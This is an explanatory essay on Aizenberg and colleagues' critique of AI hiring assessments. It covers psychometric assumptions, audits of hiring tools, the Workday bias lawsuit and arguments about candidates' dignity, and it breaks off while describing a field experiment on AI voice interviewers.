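# Evgeni Aizenberg on AI hiring assessments and job seekers' autonomy over self-representation

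## The 2023 paper and the hiring tools it examines

An AI hiring assessment is software that turns a candidate's recorded answers, game play or documents into scores or rankings for an employer. In *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*, Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023) argue that such software cannot capture qualities like teamwork or creativity, whose meaning depends on the setting and the other people in it. They argue that scoring these qualities is scientifically doubtful and also wrongs candidates by taking away what they call autonomy over self-representation, a person's ability to present their identity, experience and aspirations directly and to help shape how others see them.

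Evgeni Aizenberg comes from computer science at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and Jeroen van den Hoven from its faculty of technology, policy and management. Matthew Dennis was at Eindhoven University of Technology. The journal *AI and Society* published their paper online on 21 October 2023 and later in the second issue of its 2025 volume, so citations may give either year.

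The paper is nine pages of conceptual analysis. The authors drew on several decades of work on testing and measurement to examine what assumptions about people are needed for hiring software to score them. They tested no product and collected no data, so the paper doesn't show how often hiring software misjudges people. The two job interviews they compare, one face to face and one with software, are invented and, by their own account, schematic.

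### From a recording to a ranking

The authors take their examples from the vendors HireVue, pymetrics and Harver. HireVue writes of competencies, skills, personality traits and emotional intelligence, while the other two prefer phrases like "soft skills" and "cognitive and emotional attributes". The authors use "attribute" for anything of this kind that an assessment is said to measure.

*The Next Generation of Assessments* (Mondragon, Leutner and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by four HireVue staff, describes the company's process. The process starts with a job analysis, a study of what a particular job demands. HireVue uses this analysis to write interview questions, usually about something the candidate has done or would do in an imagined situation at work. Each question is meant to draw out answers that bear on a chosen attribute. The candidate then records the answers on any device,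 at any hour, with no interviewer present, in a format called an asynchronous interview. The average recording lasts 15 to 20 minutes.

Next, software transcribes the speech, and a language-processing program turns the transcript into data. A statistical model that the developers built beforehand to link such data to competencies then converts the data into scores. For example, a story about settling a quarrel over the shift rota might receive a teamwork score. The score depends on how answers with similar features correlated with teamwork among the people whose data was used to build the model.

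Games work the same way but use different data. The candidate plays a series of short games, 6 to 15 minutes in all, while software logs how many levels they win or lose and how far they get. HireVue keeps the games short by making them harder after a success and easier after a failure. Developers link these logs statistically to an attribute and check the result against an accepted test of the same attribute. This could plausibly work for memory or arithmetic, but HireVue also offers games as a measure of empathy and influence, where only the statistics connect losing a level with being a certain sort of colleague.

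The last step combines the attributes into "job fit", which HireVue defines as "the optimal combination of personality traits, cognitive ability, and competency areas" for a set of roles. The interview and games together take under half an hour. What the employer sees has varied. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, told SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, in early 2021 that employers generally saw candidates grouped into tiers by likelihood of success, without individual scores. In Aizenberg and colleagues' invented example, the hiring manager sees each candidate's scores next to everyone else's.

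Either display shows the employer whom to look at first, so the difference between them matters less than it might seem. Employers buy the software largely to avoid watching every recording, though recruiters keep their discretion and can watch any they like, as Mondragon and colleagues stress.

Vendors most plainly promise to save time. Parker described customers who interviewed thousands of people a day across hundreds of shops, and said that no team of humans could interview a thousand people the same way. Vendors also promise less prejudice. HireVue (2026) still tells customers that its systems can "detect and avoid or mitigate any bias with great accuracy". Vendors say candidates benefit too. According to HireVue's 2021 figures, from 1.5 million candidates, 80% enjoyed the interview and appreciated the chance to set themselves apart.

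Mondragon and colleagues say the newer assessments give candidates "room to tell their stories", which is close to what Aizenberg and colleagues say the software takes away. Both descriptions can be accurate, since candidates do get to tell a story on camera. The disagreement is about what happens next, when the employer receives a score and the candidate is not there to explain what the story meant.

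### What a trustworthy score needs

Two terms from psychological testing, reliability and validity, recur throughout the dispute. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. If a candidate scores high on adaptability on Monday and low on Thursday, though nothing has changed in between, the test is unreliable. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as what it claims to show or predict. A test that scores the same candidate consistently can still be invalid if there is little evidence that its scores reflect adaptability.

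Vendors can validate their scores by comparing them with an established test of the same attribute or with later job outcomes, such as performance ratings or how long people stay. HireVue's products roughly follow this split. Its modular assessments combine ready-made measures of particular competencies, while its custom assessments start from performance data for one role at one company.

A score might predict who will still be working at a call centre in a year without measuring teamwork at all. Aizenberg and colleagues mainly criticise the claim that a test measures an attribute. Comparing one teamwork test with another assumes that each person has a stable amount of teamwork that both tests can measure. That assumption is the core of what they call the psychometric paradigm. Less of their criticism would apply to a vendor who promised only to predict staff turnover, although candidates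 would have no more say in the result.

### After facial analysis

For some years HireVue's software also analysed facial movements, such as a smile or a furrowed brow, as part of its assessment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission about this and about the opacity of the company's algorithms. About a year later, on 12 January 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis (EPIC, 2021). According to SHRM, the company had already dropped the feature in March 2020, after its own research found that visual data added little once language analysis had improved. Parker said that facial analysis "wasn't worth the concern".

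HireVue continued to analyze voice a little longer. In February 2021 its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that pauses and tone were still small factors in the model and that the company was reviewing them for bias. That October, Mondragon and colleagues wrote that HireVue scored interviews entirely on the content of what candidates said.

On this point, then, the 2023 paper was behind its best-known example. In the authors' invented interview, the software scans the candidate's facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, more than three years after HireVue had given up on faces. Their example loses some force as a result, since many readers will object to face-scoring whatever they think of the rest. The argument itself survives. A transcript is still a response to a preset question, and a model still turns it into a score that the candidate cannot discuss. (HireVue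 could fairly reply that the words of an answer are at least the part a candidate chooses.)

A more important change since then is that some hiring tools now use language models to compare interview transcripts, résumés and recruiters' feedback with a rubric (a written list of criteria). Others are recruiting agents, which search for candidates and adapt their next step to what they find. Zhao and Wei (2026) describe both kinds in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 representative works on AI in recruitment, but they do not offer the selection as a measure of how common each kind is.

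According to HRTech Cube's *Hirevue Announced the Launch of Assessment Builder*, HireVue's Assessment Builder uses AI to analyse a job description and help an employer put together an assessment in minutes. The employer can choose to leave out AI scoring.

Conversational AI interviewers run on a language model, talk with the candidate and can ask follow-up questions. In a recorded interview, the candidate can't tell how the software is interpreting an answer. A follow-up question gives at least a hint, and a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Aizenberg and colleagues wrote about recorded interviews, so conversational interviewers pose the strongest challenge to their argument.

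### Where the idea came from

Two of the three authors had connected dignity with self-representation three years earlier. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) set out a method for turning the broad values of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights into requirements for particular systems. Designers start from a value such as privacy, work out with the people affected what it implies in that case (informed consent, for example), and turn that into something an engineer can build, such as an explicit opt-in. Aizenberg and van den Hoven put human dignity above all the other values. They explained it through the ways people can violate it. One of these, taken from the philosophical literature, was making someone lose autonomy over their own representation.

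Aizenberg and van den Hoven gave hiring as one example, along with credit scoring, criminal risk and employee monitoring. They argued that in all of these, what the software predicts is fluid and open to dispute. People disagree about what makes a good employee, and the answer varies between workplaces. Software needs a fixed definition, so somebody chooses one, and employees are then judged by it. An employee who wants a high score has to behave as that definition requires, whatever their own personality and wishes. They used the term data determinism for the wider pattern, in which institutions judge people by what statistics suggest they might do rather than by what they have done and intend to do.

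Their 2020 remedy relied mainly on telling people when software is profiling them, giving them reasons they can understand, and letting them contest the outcome. The 2023 paper deals only with hiring but raises a more basic problem. Suppose a candidate contests a teamwork score of 62. The appeal makes sense only if some other score would have been right. If teamwork has no single true value, a successful appeal only replaces one wrong score with another.

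In their 2023 paper, Aizenberg and his co-authors call for "negotiation of meaning", an exchange in which the candidate and employer work out what an experience or quality means before anyone settles on a judgement.

### A debate about bias

Most academic work on the ethics and law of hiring algorithms had been about bias and discrimination. Aizenberg and colleagues do not dispute that this work is important, but they argue that self-representation deserves as much attention as fairness, explainability and privacy, and that work on those three does not deal with it.

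A hiring tool that passed men and women, and older and younger people, at exactly the same rate would satisfy the four-fifths rule. This American rule of thumb, which HireVue applies to its own assessments, raises a flag when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. But candidates would still have no part in making their teamwork scores. HireVue publishes its *2025 Explainability Statement* partly to help customers meet their duties under data protection law. Candidates who read it may understand the process better, but they gain no influence over their scores. Unequal treatment and lack of influence can overlap, since a model that handles unusual answers badly will probably fail some groups more often than others. Fixing the unequal failure rates would still not give candidates a say in how they are scored.

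The courts, too, are mostly asking about bias, as in the leading American case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI hiring tools, and all of them rejected him. The judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination. The case went ahead on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others, as the Dayton radio station BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

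In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In the summer of 2026, Workday kept its bias-testing data private under attorney-client privilege, but failed to get rid of the claims under California law or to win a quick appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's running list of developments in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

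The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for permission to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined there is "no evidence" that its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

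The court has not ruled on any of this, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The second argument relates to Aizenberg and van den Hoven's warning in their 2020 paper that people can hardly defend their autonomy if they do not know that software is profiling them. If Workday is right about the evidence, most people in the collective cannot show whether its software scored them, let alone dispute a score.

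## Deciding whether an attribute can be scored

An employer who buys a teamwork score assumes that teamwork is the kind of thing a number can describe. Aizenberg and colleagues ask what would have to be true of an attribute for that to hold. They find four assumptions in the psychometric paradigm, the approach to testing that AI hiring assessments share with older questionnaires:

1. The attribute stays the same across time and settings.
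2. Each person has a true value of it, called the true score.
3. If measurements of the same person differ, the difference is error.
4. Numbers on a scale can represent the attribute meaningfully.

A true score is the average a person would get across all the conditions the tester considers acceptable. Nobody can test a person under all of them, so testers estimate the true score from a handful of answers.

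Aizenberg and colleagues took the list mainly from Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky's 1998 work on assessing complex performances such as teaching, and from Govaerts and van der Vleuten's *Validity in work-based assessment* (2013), written for medical educators. The criticisms in both works carry over to hiring well enough, because hiring tests rest on the same theory, but the alternatives they propose may not. A hospital can watch a trainee for months before judging them, while a recruiter may have half an hour. Govaerts and van der Vleuten also hold qualitative assessment to its own standards of rigour, so their work does not support an interviewer who simply trusts a first impression.

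For the first assumption, Aizenberg and colleagues quote a 1991 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*, where Shavelson and Webb write that testers assume a person is in a "steady state", so that differences between occasions count as error and not as learning. That passage is about differences over time, and it doesn't commit a tester to believing that people perform equally well in every setting. The rest of the textbook is largely about how to deal with performance that varies by setting.

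### Lifting a weight and working in a team

Some attributes fit the four assumptions well. Aizenberg and colleagues give the example of lifting a specific weight. The number of kilograms is clearly connected to what the person did, and everyone can see whether the bar left the ground. A candidate will do a little better on some days than others, but over a few weeks it makes sense to treat this as random variation around a real level of strength.

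Aizenberg and colleagues call attributes like teamwork socially constructed, meaning that a person and the people they deal with work out together what the attribute means in a particular setting. One person shows teamwork by covering a colleague's shift, and another by telling the group that its plan won't work. Whether the blunt objection counts as good teamwork depends partly on the group, since some teams rely on people who object like that and others can't stand them. On this view, no one's teamwork has a single true value that a test could find. When a person's teamwork varies from place to place, the variation is information about how they could contribute to a job, and a tester who treats it as error loses that information.

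Here Aizenberg and colleagues cite *Noise*, the 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in a footnote that describes it as a "spirited defense" of using AI to reduce unwanted variability in human judgement. It's a pity they don't discuss it further, because the book is mostly about a different kind of variation. Kahneman and his co-authors worry about two interviewers giving the same candidate different marks, while Aizenberg and colleagues worry about a candidate who really does behave differently in different places. An employer could want to remove the differences between interviewers but keep the differences in how a candidate behaves.

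### When the test becomes the definition

Employers still want teamwork scores, so someone has to define teamwork. Aizenberg and colleagues argue that in practice the test becomes the definition. If a candidate asks what the teamwork score measures, the only accurate answer is "whatever this test scores". They draw this criticism from Delandshere and Petrosky, who complained that test developers had commonly defined attributes by the tests for them and the statistics applied to the results, without a theory of the attribute itself.

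They trace the habit to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who defined measurement in 1946 as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Almost any scoring rule fits this definition, even one that awards a point of teamwork each time a candidate says "we". The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists usually assume attributes are quantities and seldom check whether they are.

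Vendors check their teamwork scores against an established test, but this leaves open whether the established test itself measures teamwork. To answer that, someone has to define teamwork without referring to a test.

At least some attributes can be defined before anyone designs a test for them. In *On the measurement of competency*, Shavelson (2010) argues that the definition should come first and guide the choice of tasks. He built his own from definitions of competence he found on the web, and concluded that testers should observe people doing real-life tasks under standard conditions. So the circularity is a bad habit, not an inherent part of all testing. But Shavelson also admitted that people do not all share one notion of competence, and that his definition left out "people skills", which matter for scoring teamwork.

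### Two candidates with the same average

An invented example shows why it matters whether variation is treated as error. Candidates A and B have each worked on four warehouse crews, and someone who knew each crew well has rated their teamwork out of 10.

| | Small day crew | Large night crew | Small stockroom crew | Large loading crew | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
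| B | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

A and B look equal to a hiring manager who sees only their averages. But B got a 9 on both small crews and a 3 on both large ones. Under the third assumption, B is a 6 whom the raters marked too high twice and too low twice, though the pattern looks much more like a real effect of crew size on B than like careless rating. A manager should therefore prefer B for a small crew and probably A for a large one.

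Even the tie depends on the fourth assumption. Averaging makes sense only if the step from 3 to 6 is as big as the step from 6 to 9. If the raters meant only "worse", "middling" and "better", the lowest mark could just as well be 1 or 5 instead of 3, since neither changes the order. B would average 5 and lose to A if the lowest mark were 1, but would average 7 and win if it were 5.

The example is also a weaker objection to scoring than it may seem, since numbers showed where B works well. An employer with four scores for each candidate would have no trouble choosing. Combining the four into a single score caused the problem.

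Specialists in testing have had a method for this since the 1970s. Generalizability theory, the subject of Shavelson and Webb's textbook, splits the variation in a set of scores into parts. One part comes from lasting differences between people, another from some tasks or settings being harder than others, another from differences between raters. A further part, the interaction, comes from particular people doing better in particular settings. For the eight ratings above, the calculation puts the lasting difference between A and B at zero and assigns all the variation to the interaction. (With only one rating per person per crew, the interaction is mixed up with random error. It is the repeated pattern across two small and two large crews that makes error an unlikely explanation for B.)

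Real data can look like this. In a study that Shavelson describes, pairs of examiners watched US Navy machinist's mates, who maintain ships' machinery, perform 11 tasks from their job. Lasting differences between the sailors accounted for only about 14% of the variation in scores, and differences in task difficulty for 22%. The interaction between sailor and task accounted for 60%, so a sailor who did well at one task could easily do badly at the next. The examiners agreed so closely that differences between them, the kind of variation Kahneman and his co-authors worry about, added almost nothing. Most of the variation was the kind Aizenberg and colleagues care about.

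These results also let a tester work out how many tasks a dependable score would need. The reliability of an average score is

reliability = P / (P + E / n)

where P is the variance between people, E is the variance from the interaction and leftover error, and n is the number of tasks. For the machinists P was 6.26 and E was 27.31. Eleven tasks give a reliability of 0.72, and Shavelson notes that six more would raise it to 0.80. The same formula gives 0.19 for a single task, and it takes 40 tasks to reach 0.90, a common minimum for decisions about individuals. An interview question about teamwork is not a machinist's task, and its numbers could be better or worse. Still, a vendor who scores an attribute from one or two recorded answers ought to have evidence that the problem is smaller there.

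Maintaining an engine is much closer to lifting a weight than to teamwork, yet the machinists' performance still depended heavily on the task, so the line between the two kinds of attribute is blurrier than Aizenberg and colleagues suggest. This dependence is also a problem for the testers, but they could handle it by sampling more tasks or narrowing their claim. Shavelson and Webb let the person making the decision choose which conditions count. An employer hiring for a small crew can count only small crews, and then A consistently scores 6 and B consistently scores 9. A true score in this theory is only an average over conditions that somebody has specified, which might all fall within three months, though Aizenberg and colleagues write as if it had to be independent of context and time.

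Generalizability theory works less well for people who change. Candidate C, for example, might have ratings of 3, 4, 6 and 8 on successive crews. The average is 5.25, but C seems to be learning fast, so the last rating is probably the best guide to the next job. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, conceded that the theory is of limited use for distinguishing real changes over time from random fluctuation.

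Generalizability theory doesn't determine what "teamwork" should mean. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2025) gives the example of an investigator, Smith, who is studying essay tests and chooses college instructors with doctorates in English as the possible raters. Smith's results may be of little use to another investigator who cares only about how high school teachers would mark the essays, so Brennan advises reading Smith's definitions carefully. That is sensible advice for researchers, who can run their own study, but a candidate whose idea of teamwork differs from the vendor's can't do that. If the raters on B's large crews were marking obedience and the raters on the small crews were marking initiative, the 3s and the 9s were never scores of the same thing, and splitting up the variation wouldn't reveal it. The statistics therefore don't answer this part of the argument. More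 scores, or narrower ones, may be enough when teamwork only varies with the setting, but disagreement about what it means is a reason to doubt that the scores belong on one scale.

### Prediction without measurement

If people with high scores turn out to do the job better, an employer may not much care whether the score measures teamwork.

Aizenberg and colleagues don't really answer this. They say they did not address the assumptions behind the mapping from measurements to scores, the step where a developer builds in any prediction. They object only that the mapping scores a candidate against the people in the developer's data. That may be a fair complaint about how hiring software treats individuals, but it doesn't show that the predictions are bad.

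Research on ordinary interviews makes the reply stronger. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewer rates the answers on a scale fixed in advance. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens re-estimated how well common selection methods predict job performance, after finding that earlier reviews had over-corrected their figures. Structured interviews predicted it best, with an average correlation of 0.42 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). Unstructured interviews, which are closer to free conversation, averaged 0.19. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences in performance that each type accounts for, roughly 18% for structured interviews and 4% for unstructured ones.

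This is awkward for Aizenberg and colleagues, whose model of a good interview is an open conversation between a candidate and a hiring manager. The freedom to wander may let the two negotiate meaning, but it may also make the employer's predictions worse. Worse predictions also harm candidates, some of whom are turned down for jobs they would have done well.

However, these figures come overwhelmingly from interviews that people conducted and scored, so a vendor of AI hiring assessments needs separate evidence for its software. In a 2023 follow-up article, Sackett and his colleagues also warned employers to look at how much results vary around the average and to distinguish methods from attributes. An interview is a method that one employer may use to ask about teamwork and another to ask about tax law, so an average over both can't show that either employer measured teamwork.

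"Job performance" in these studies is often a supervisor's rating. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, discusses the difficulty of measuring the performance that selection tests are supposed to predict, known as the "criterion problem", and counts it among the most important and most difficult problems in personnel research. A supervisor who rates someone's teamwork is scoring a contested attribute, just as the software did. If supervisors give high marks to people who never object to anything, then software that accurately predicts those marks will find employers more people like that. Its scores will correlate strongly with the supervisors' ratings, but the correlation won't resolve the disagreement about what teamwork means.

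Employers can avoid some of this by choosing better outcomes. Shavelson recounts how the US Congress did so in the 1980s, when the armed forces defended their enlistment tests by showing that recruits with high scores got good grades in training. Congress wanted to know about performance on the job, so the services built hands-on tests. Somebody still had to decide what the job consisted of. When experts picked 22 of the 124 tasks in a Navy radio operator's job, they leaned towards tasks that sailors did often and that were less complicated than average. The National Academy of Sciences recommended some form of random sampling instead, but an employer assessing teamwork has no such list of tasks to sample from.

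So the rejoinder is strong when the outcome is a rating of something contested, and much weaker when it is a count of errors or whether a person stayed a year. An employer with good evidence that the score predicts outcomes of the second kind has a reason to use it, but not to label it "teamwork".

Recorded interviews and free conversation share another problem, which is that the candidate talks about work instead of doing it. Shavelson reports that one pupil got a perfect score on a hands-on electricity task and zero on a short-answer version of the same task. When asked on paper how to find out what was inside a sealed box, the pupil suggested opening it with a screwdriver, weighing it or shaking it. Some people are presumably good at working in teams but bad at describing how they do it, and a sympathetic interviewer might miss them as easily as software would.

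### Two audits of hiring software

Aizenberg and colleagues cite an audit that found two products unreliable. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which inferred personality traits from résumés and social media profiles. They recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, bought subscriptions to both products, and ran the students' documents through them between November 2020 and September 2021. They then changed one thing at a time and checked whether the old and new scores had a correlation of at least 0.90.

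Crystal failed when the researchers merely changed the file format. Scores from a PDF and from the plain text of the same résumé correlated at 0.82 for the trait the company called dominance, and at 0.83 for influence. A few students' steadiness scores roughly doubled or halved. Between a student's résumé and LinkedIn profile, which the vendors treated as interchangeable, Crystal's correlations ran from 0.23 to 0.53. Humantic AI coped well with file formats, but adding a LinkedIn link to a résumé could change its scores almost completely, with a correlation of 0.08 for extraversion. (Four months separated those two runs, so the link may not explain all of the change.)

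Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. The result is now several years old and covers only two products, and the participants were all technical students at one university. The researchers also deliberately left the four assumptions untested. They wrote that they were neither challenging nor affirming the idea that personality is measurable, only testing whether the products met standards implied by the vendors' own claims. Someone who firmly believed in true scores would condemn a tool whose scores change with the file format, and more confidently than Aizenberg and colleagues could.

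Hiring software built on language models has its own problems. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four openly available models as résumé screeners for 14 roles in India, from backend software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each role they generated a résumé that met every requirement, then made 14 variants by removing required qualifications or adding desirable ones. Fifteen experts checked the results and agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average. Each model assessed each of the 210 résumés 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

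Scores out of 100 tracked changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. MiniMax-M3, for example, gave the software engineer's complete résumé an average of 72 and the version without three required qualifications an average of 59.5, but it shortlisted the incomplete version every time. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés together, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first.

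The same score also meant different things across models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's acceptances from its rejections, and found cut-offs from 53 to 73. A candidate with a 60 would be above the cut-off for two of the models and below it for the other two. An employer who switched models but kept the old pass mark could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

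Roy and colleagues note that their experiments do not establish whether the scores predict job performance. The experiments also provide little evidence about teamwork, because they used qualifications such as experience with databases, which a résumé either documents or doesn't. That makes the order effect more worrying for employers but less useful as evidence for Aizenberg and colleagues' argument. Unreliability in particular tools does not prove that some attributes have no true value. Even if a developer fixed every fault found in both audits, so that the software gave each candidate the same teamwork score on any day and in any file format, the candidate and the employer could still mean different things by teamwork.

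## Judging whether candidates can represent themselves

In a conversation, a candidate who suspects that the employer means something different by "teamwork" can ask, or can retell a story with a different emphasis. Aizenberg and colleagues argue that candidates lose something morally important when software replaces that conversation, and they illustrate the loss with two invented interviews.

In one scenario, a job seeker called Paul meets an employer called Michelle face to face, and she asks what he thinks healthy and productive teamwork looks like. Paul tells her that during the Covid-19 pandemic several people on his team fell ill, and for a few tense months he and his colleagues filled in for each other while struggling to keep up with the work. Michelle may not understand the story as he does. But Paul can see her reaction, and if she takes the story as, say, a complaint about bad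 management, he can explain how the experience changed the way he works in teams.

In the other, Paul records the same story for an AI hiring assessment. The software scores him for teamwork, willingness to learn and conscientiousness, and Michelle sees his scores next to those of the other candidates. She can watch the recording, but she will probably do so only if he scores near the top.

Paul has three complaints about the recorded interview. He can't see how the software interprets him, he can't correct a misinterpretation, and Michelle may never hear his story. An employer could fix one of these without fixing the others. For example, if Michelle watched every recording, she would hear his story, but Paul still couldn't tell when she misunderstood it.

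### From a score to dignity

Laid out in steps, the ethical argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI hiring assessment represents a candidate to the employer through a fixed score for an attribute such as teamwork.
2. The candidate cannot discuss with the employer what the score means or whether it fits.
3. A candidate in that position cannot help shape how the employer sees them, and so loses autonomy over self-representation.
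4. Autonomy over self-representation is part of human dignity.
5. So the assessment infringes the candidate's dignity.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how a product works, and anyone choosing a product can check them. Step 3 is mostly a matter of definition. Step 4 needs philosophical support, which Aizenberg and colleagues draw from several earlier writers.

The philosopher Bernard Williams's posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) includes a much older essay on equality, in which he imagines a man who has spent his life trying to build a machine that could not possibly work. Technically the man is just a failed inventor, but from a human point of view he is also someone who wanted to be a successful one. Similarly, one junior executive may take pride in the job while another holds it for lack of alternatives. Williams thinks we owe each person an "effort at identification",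 an attempt to see the world, including the label they have been given, as they see it. In Aizenberg and colleagues' view, an employer who sees a candidate only as a score never makes that effort.

The link to dignity comes from Moshe Halbertal's 2015 lecture *Three Concepts of Human Dignity*, which describes three ways in which people violate dignity. Aizenberg and van den Hoven had drawn on all three in 2020. One is taking away a person's control over self-representation. Another is treating a person as exchangeable and merely a means to an end. The last is rejecting a person's "gift", which makes someone superfluous by ignoring what they contribute, hope for and could become. Rejecting the gift seems to fit Paul's case at least as well as the loss of control does, because he offers an experience as a reason to hire him and nobody takes it up.

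In *Moral identification in Identity Management Systems*, Manders-Huits and van den Hoven argue that outsiders can't represent a person on that person's behalf. Others know a person only by description, while the person knows directly the thoughts, desires and aspirations behind the facts. People also see themselves as unfinished, so even an accurate file gives a fixed picture of someone who is still changing. They mention job applicants whom employers judge on old videos and chat messages found online. They conclude that anyone who manages records about others should be modest about claiming to know who those others are.

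In practice, they asked for less than negotiation of meaning. They were writing about databases such as the Dutch electronic health record, and they accepted that institutions must sometimes describe people in standard terms. They argued that a person should then have a right to authorise and correct the description where appropriate. A hiring platform could partly provide this without a live conversation, for instance by letting Paul amend a summary of his answers before Michelle sees it.

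### How this differs from privacy

Philosophers often discuss control over self-representation in connection with privacy, where the harm is exposure. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven draw on David Velleman's account of shame, in which exposing something private undermines a person's standing as someone who manages their own public image. Aizenberg and colleagues focus on what a person *wants* others to see. If Michelle never opens Paul's recording, she intrudes on him less than any interviewer would, but his complaint is that she didn't watch it. Deleting the video sooner would protect his privacy but wouldn't help him represent himself.

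Paul's score also depends on data about people he has never met. If he is a good colleague in a way that few of them were, that may count for little. Aizenberg and colleagues see a risk of data determinism, because Michelle may trust the statistics over what Paul says he can do or plans to do.

An employer could reasonably reply that other people's records are better evidence than a candidate's promises, since nearly everyone promises to learn. Michelle presumably also compares Paul with people she has hired before, relying on memory and a much smaller sample. The complaint withstands these replies only if it is about respect as well as accuracy. According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), judging individuals only by numbers derived from data about groups involves a choice between efficiency and recognising the individual.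 An employer could make that choice knowingly, but better predictions alone don't determine which option is right.

### Control, human interviewers and exams

Aizenberg and colleagues want Paul to have a share in forming Michelle's opinion of him. They don't claim that he should control it, so their argument isn't answered by objecting that nobody controls how other people see them and that Paul has therefore lost nothing. In their example, he has no guarantee that Michelle will agree with him. On their view, she could presumably hear him out, conclude that he would be a poor colleague, and do him no wrong. But Paul also has some share in forming the opinion when the interview is recorded, since he picks the story and the words. The argument therefore depends on the claim that supplying the material for a judgement isn't enough, and that a candidate should also have some part in interpreting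 it.

Human interviewers can fail Paul too. A tired recruiter may decide in the first minute and pay little attention after that. Aizenberg and colleagues concede that people make unfounded assumptions about each other, and say that conversation needs support from training, policy and organisational process.

Their premises imply more than this concession, though. Paul also can't negotiate in a structured interview where the interviewer must follow the script. So their objection is to non-negotiable scoring, whether a person or software does it, and software matters mainly because it makes such scoring practical to apply to everyone.

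Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily help. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) argues that a "human in the loop" ensures respect for everyone affected only if that person has the time and care to look for differences the model cannot detect. Reviewing people that carefully would typically defeat the purpose of a system bought to save money.

Exams are a harder case for the argument. A student sitting an anonymous exam can't see how the marker interprets an answer, can't clarify it, and receives a mark that may decide their future. Few people call this undignified, and many students regard the anonymity as a protection. So a lack of negotiation can't be enough to infringe someone's dignity, and the argument needs another premise to get from autonomy to dignity.

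Perhaps the difference is that exams test things with an agreed meaning. People would then be entitled to negotiate only over contested attributes such as teamwork, and the ethical complaint would disappear wherever the four assumptions of the psychometric paradigm hold. But this is only part of the explanation, because judges of an anonymous poetry competition assess creativity, which is as contested as anything on HireVue's list, without consulting the poets. It presumably matters that they are judging a poem, whereas a teamwork score is supposed to describe Paul.

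A more defensible premise would be that people are entitled to a hearing when someone else judges *what they are like*, their own perspective is part of the evidence, and the judgement has serious consequences for them. Aizenberg and colleagues don't state this premise, but it fits their examples. It also narrows their conclusion, because an employer who scored a sample of Paul's work and inferred nothing about his character would probably not infringe his dignity.

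Williams doesn't supply the missing premise. He accepts that a catalogue of technical achievement has to leave out the failed inventor, and objects only to letting such criteria determine our fundamental attitude to a person. By the same reasoning, Michelle could reject Paul over a low score and still respect him. Teaching notes from Pomona College describe an unresolved tension in this part of Williams's thought. Our common humanity depends on the idea that talent and success aren't essential to who we are. That idea is hard to reconcile with giving the most desirable goods to the talented and successful, as employers do whether or not they use software.

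European law treats dignity as inviolable, but *Normative Challenges* notes that nobody has yet worked out how to put it into practice when assessing the risks of AI. Aizenberg and colleagues expect some limits on candidates' autonomy when there are many applicants, and ask employers to justify those limits strongly. It's hard to see how a justification could permit infringing something inviolable. Appealing to "respect" instead of "dignity" would support most of what they want from employers and avoid this problem.

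### When the interviewer can ask questions

Aizenberg and colleagues' claim that the algorithm in their example cannot capture the richness, context and meaning of Paul's story is out of date. A language model can infer that Paul's team covered for each other voluntarily, detect that he hasn't said what he learned, and prompt him for it. The interviewer in *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), an experiment with simulated interviews for customer support work, used a language model to take turns, clarify and adapt as the candidate spoke.

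However, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that recorded interviews are replacing face-to-face ones and that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers. Better interpretation wouldn't solve all of Paul's problems there, because a model could get his story exactly right and still give it a score that he never sees.

A large field experiment gives some idea of what changes when hiring software can hold a conversation. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications: 40,103 to an AI voice interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group in which applicants could choose between the two.

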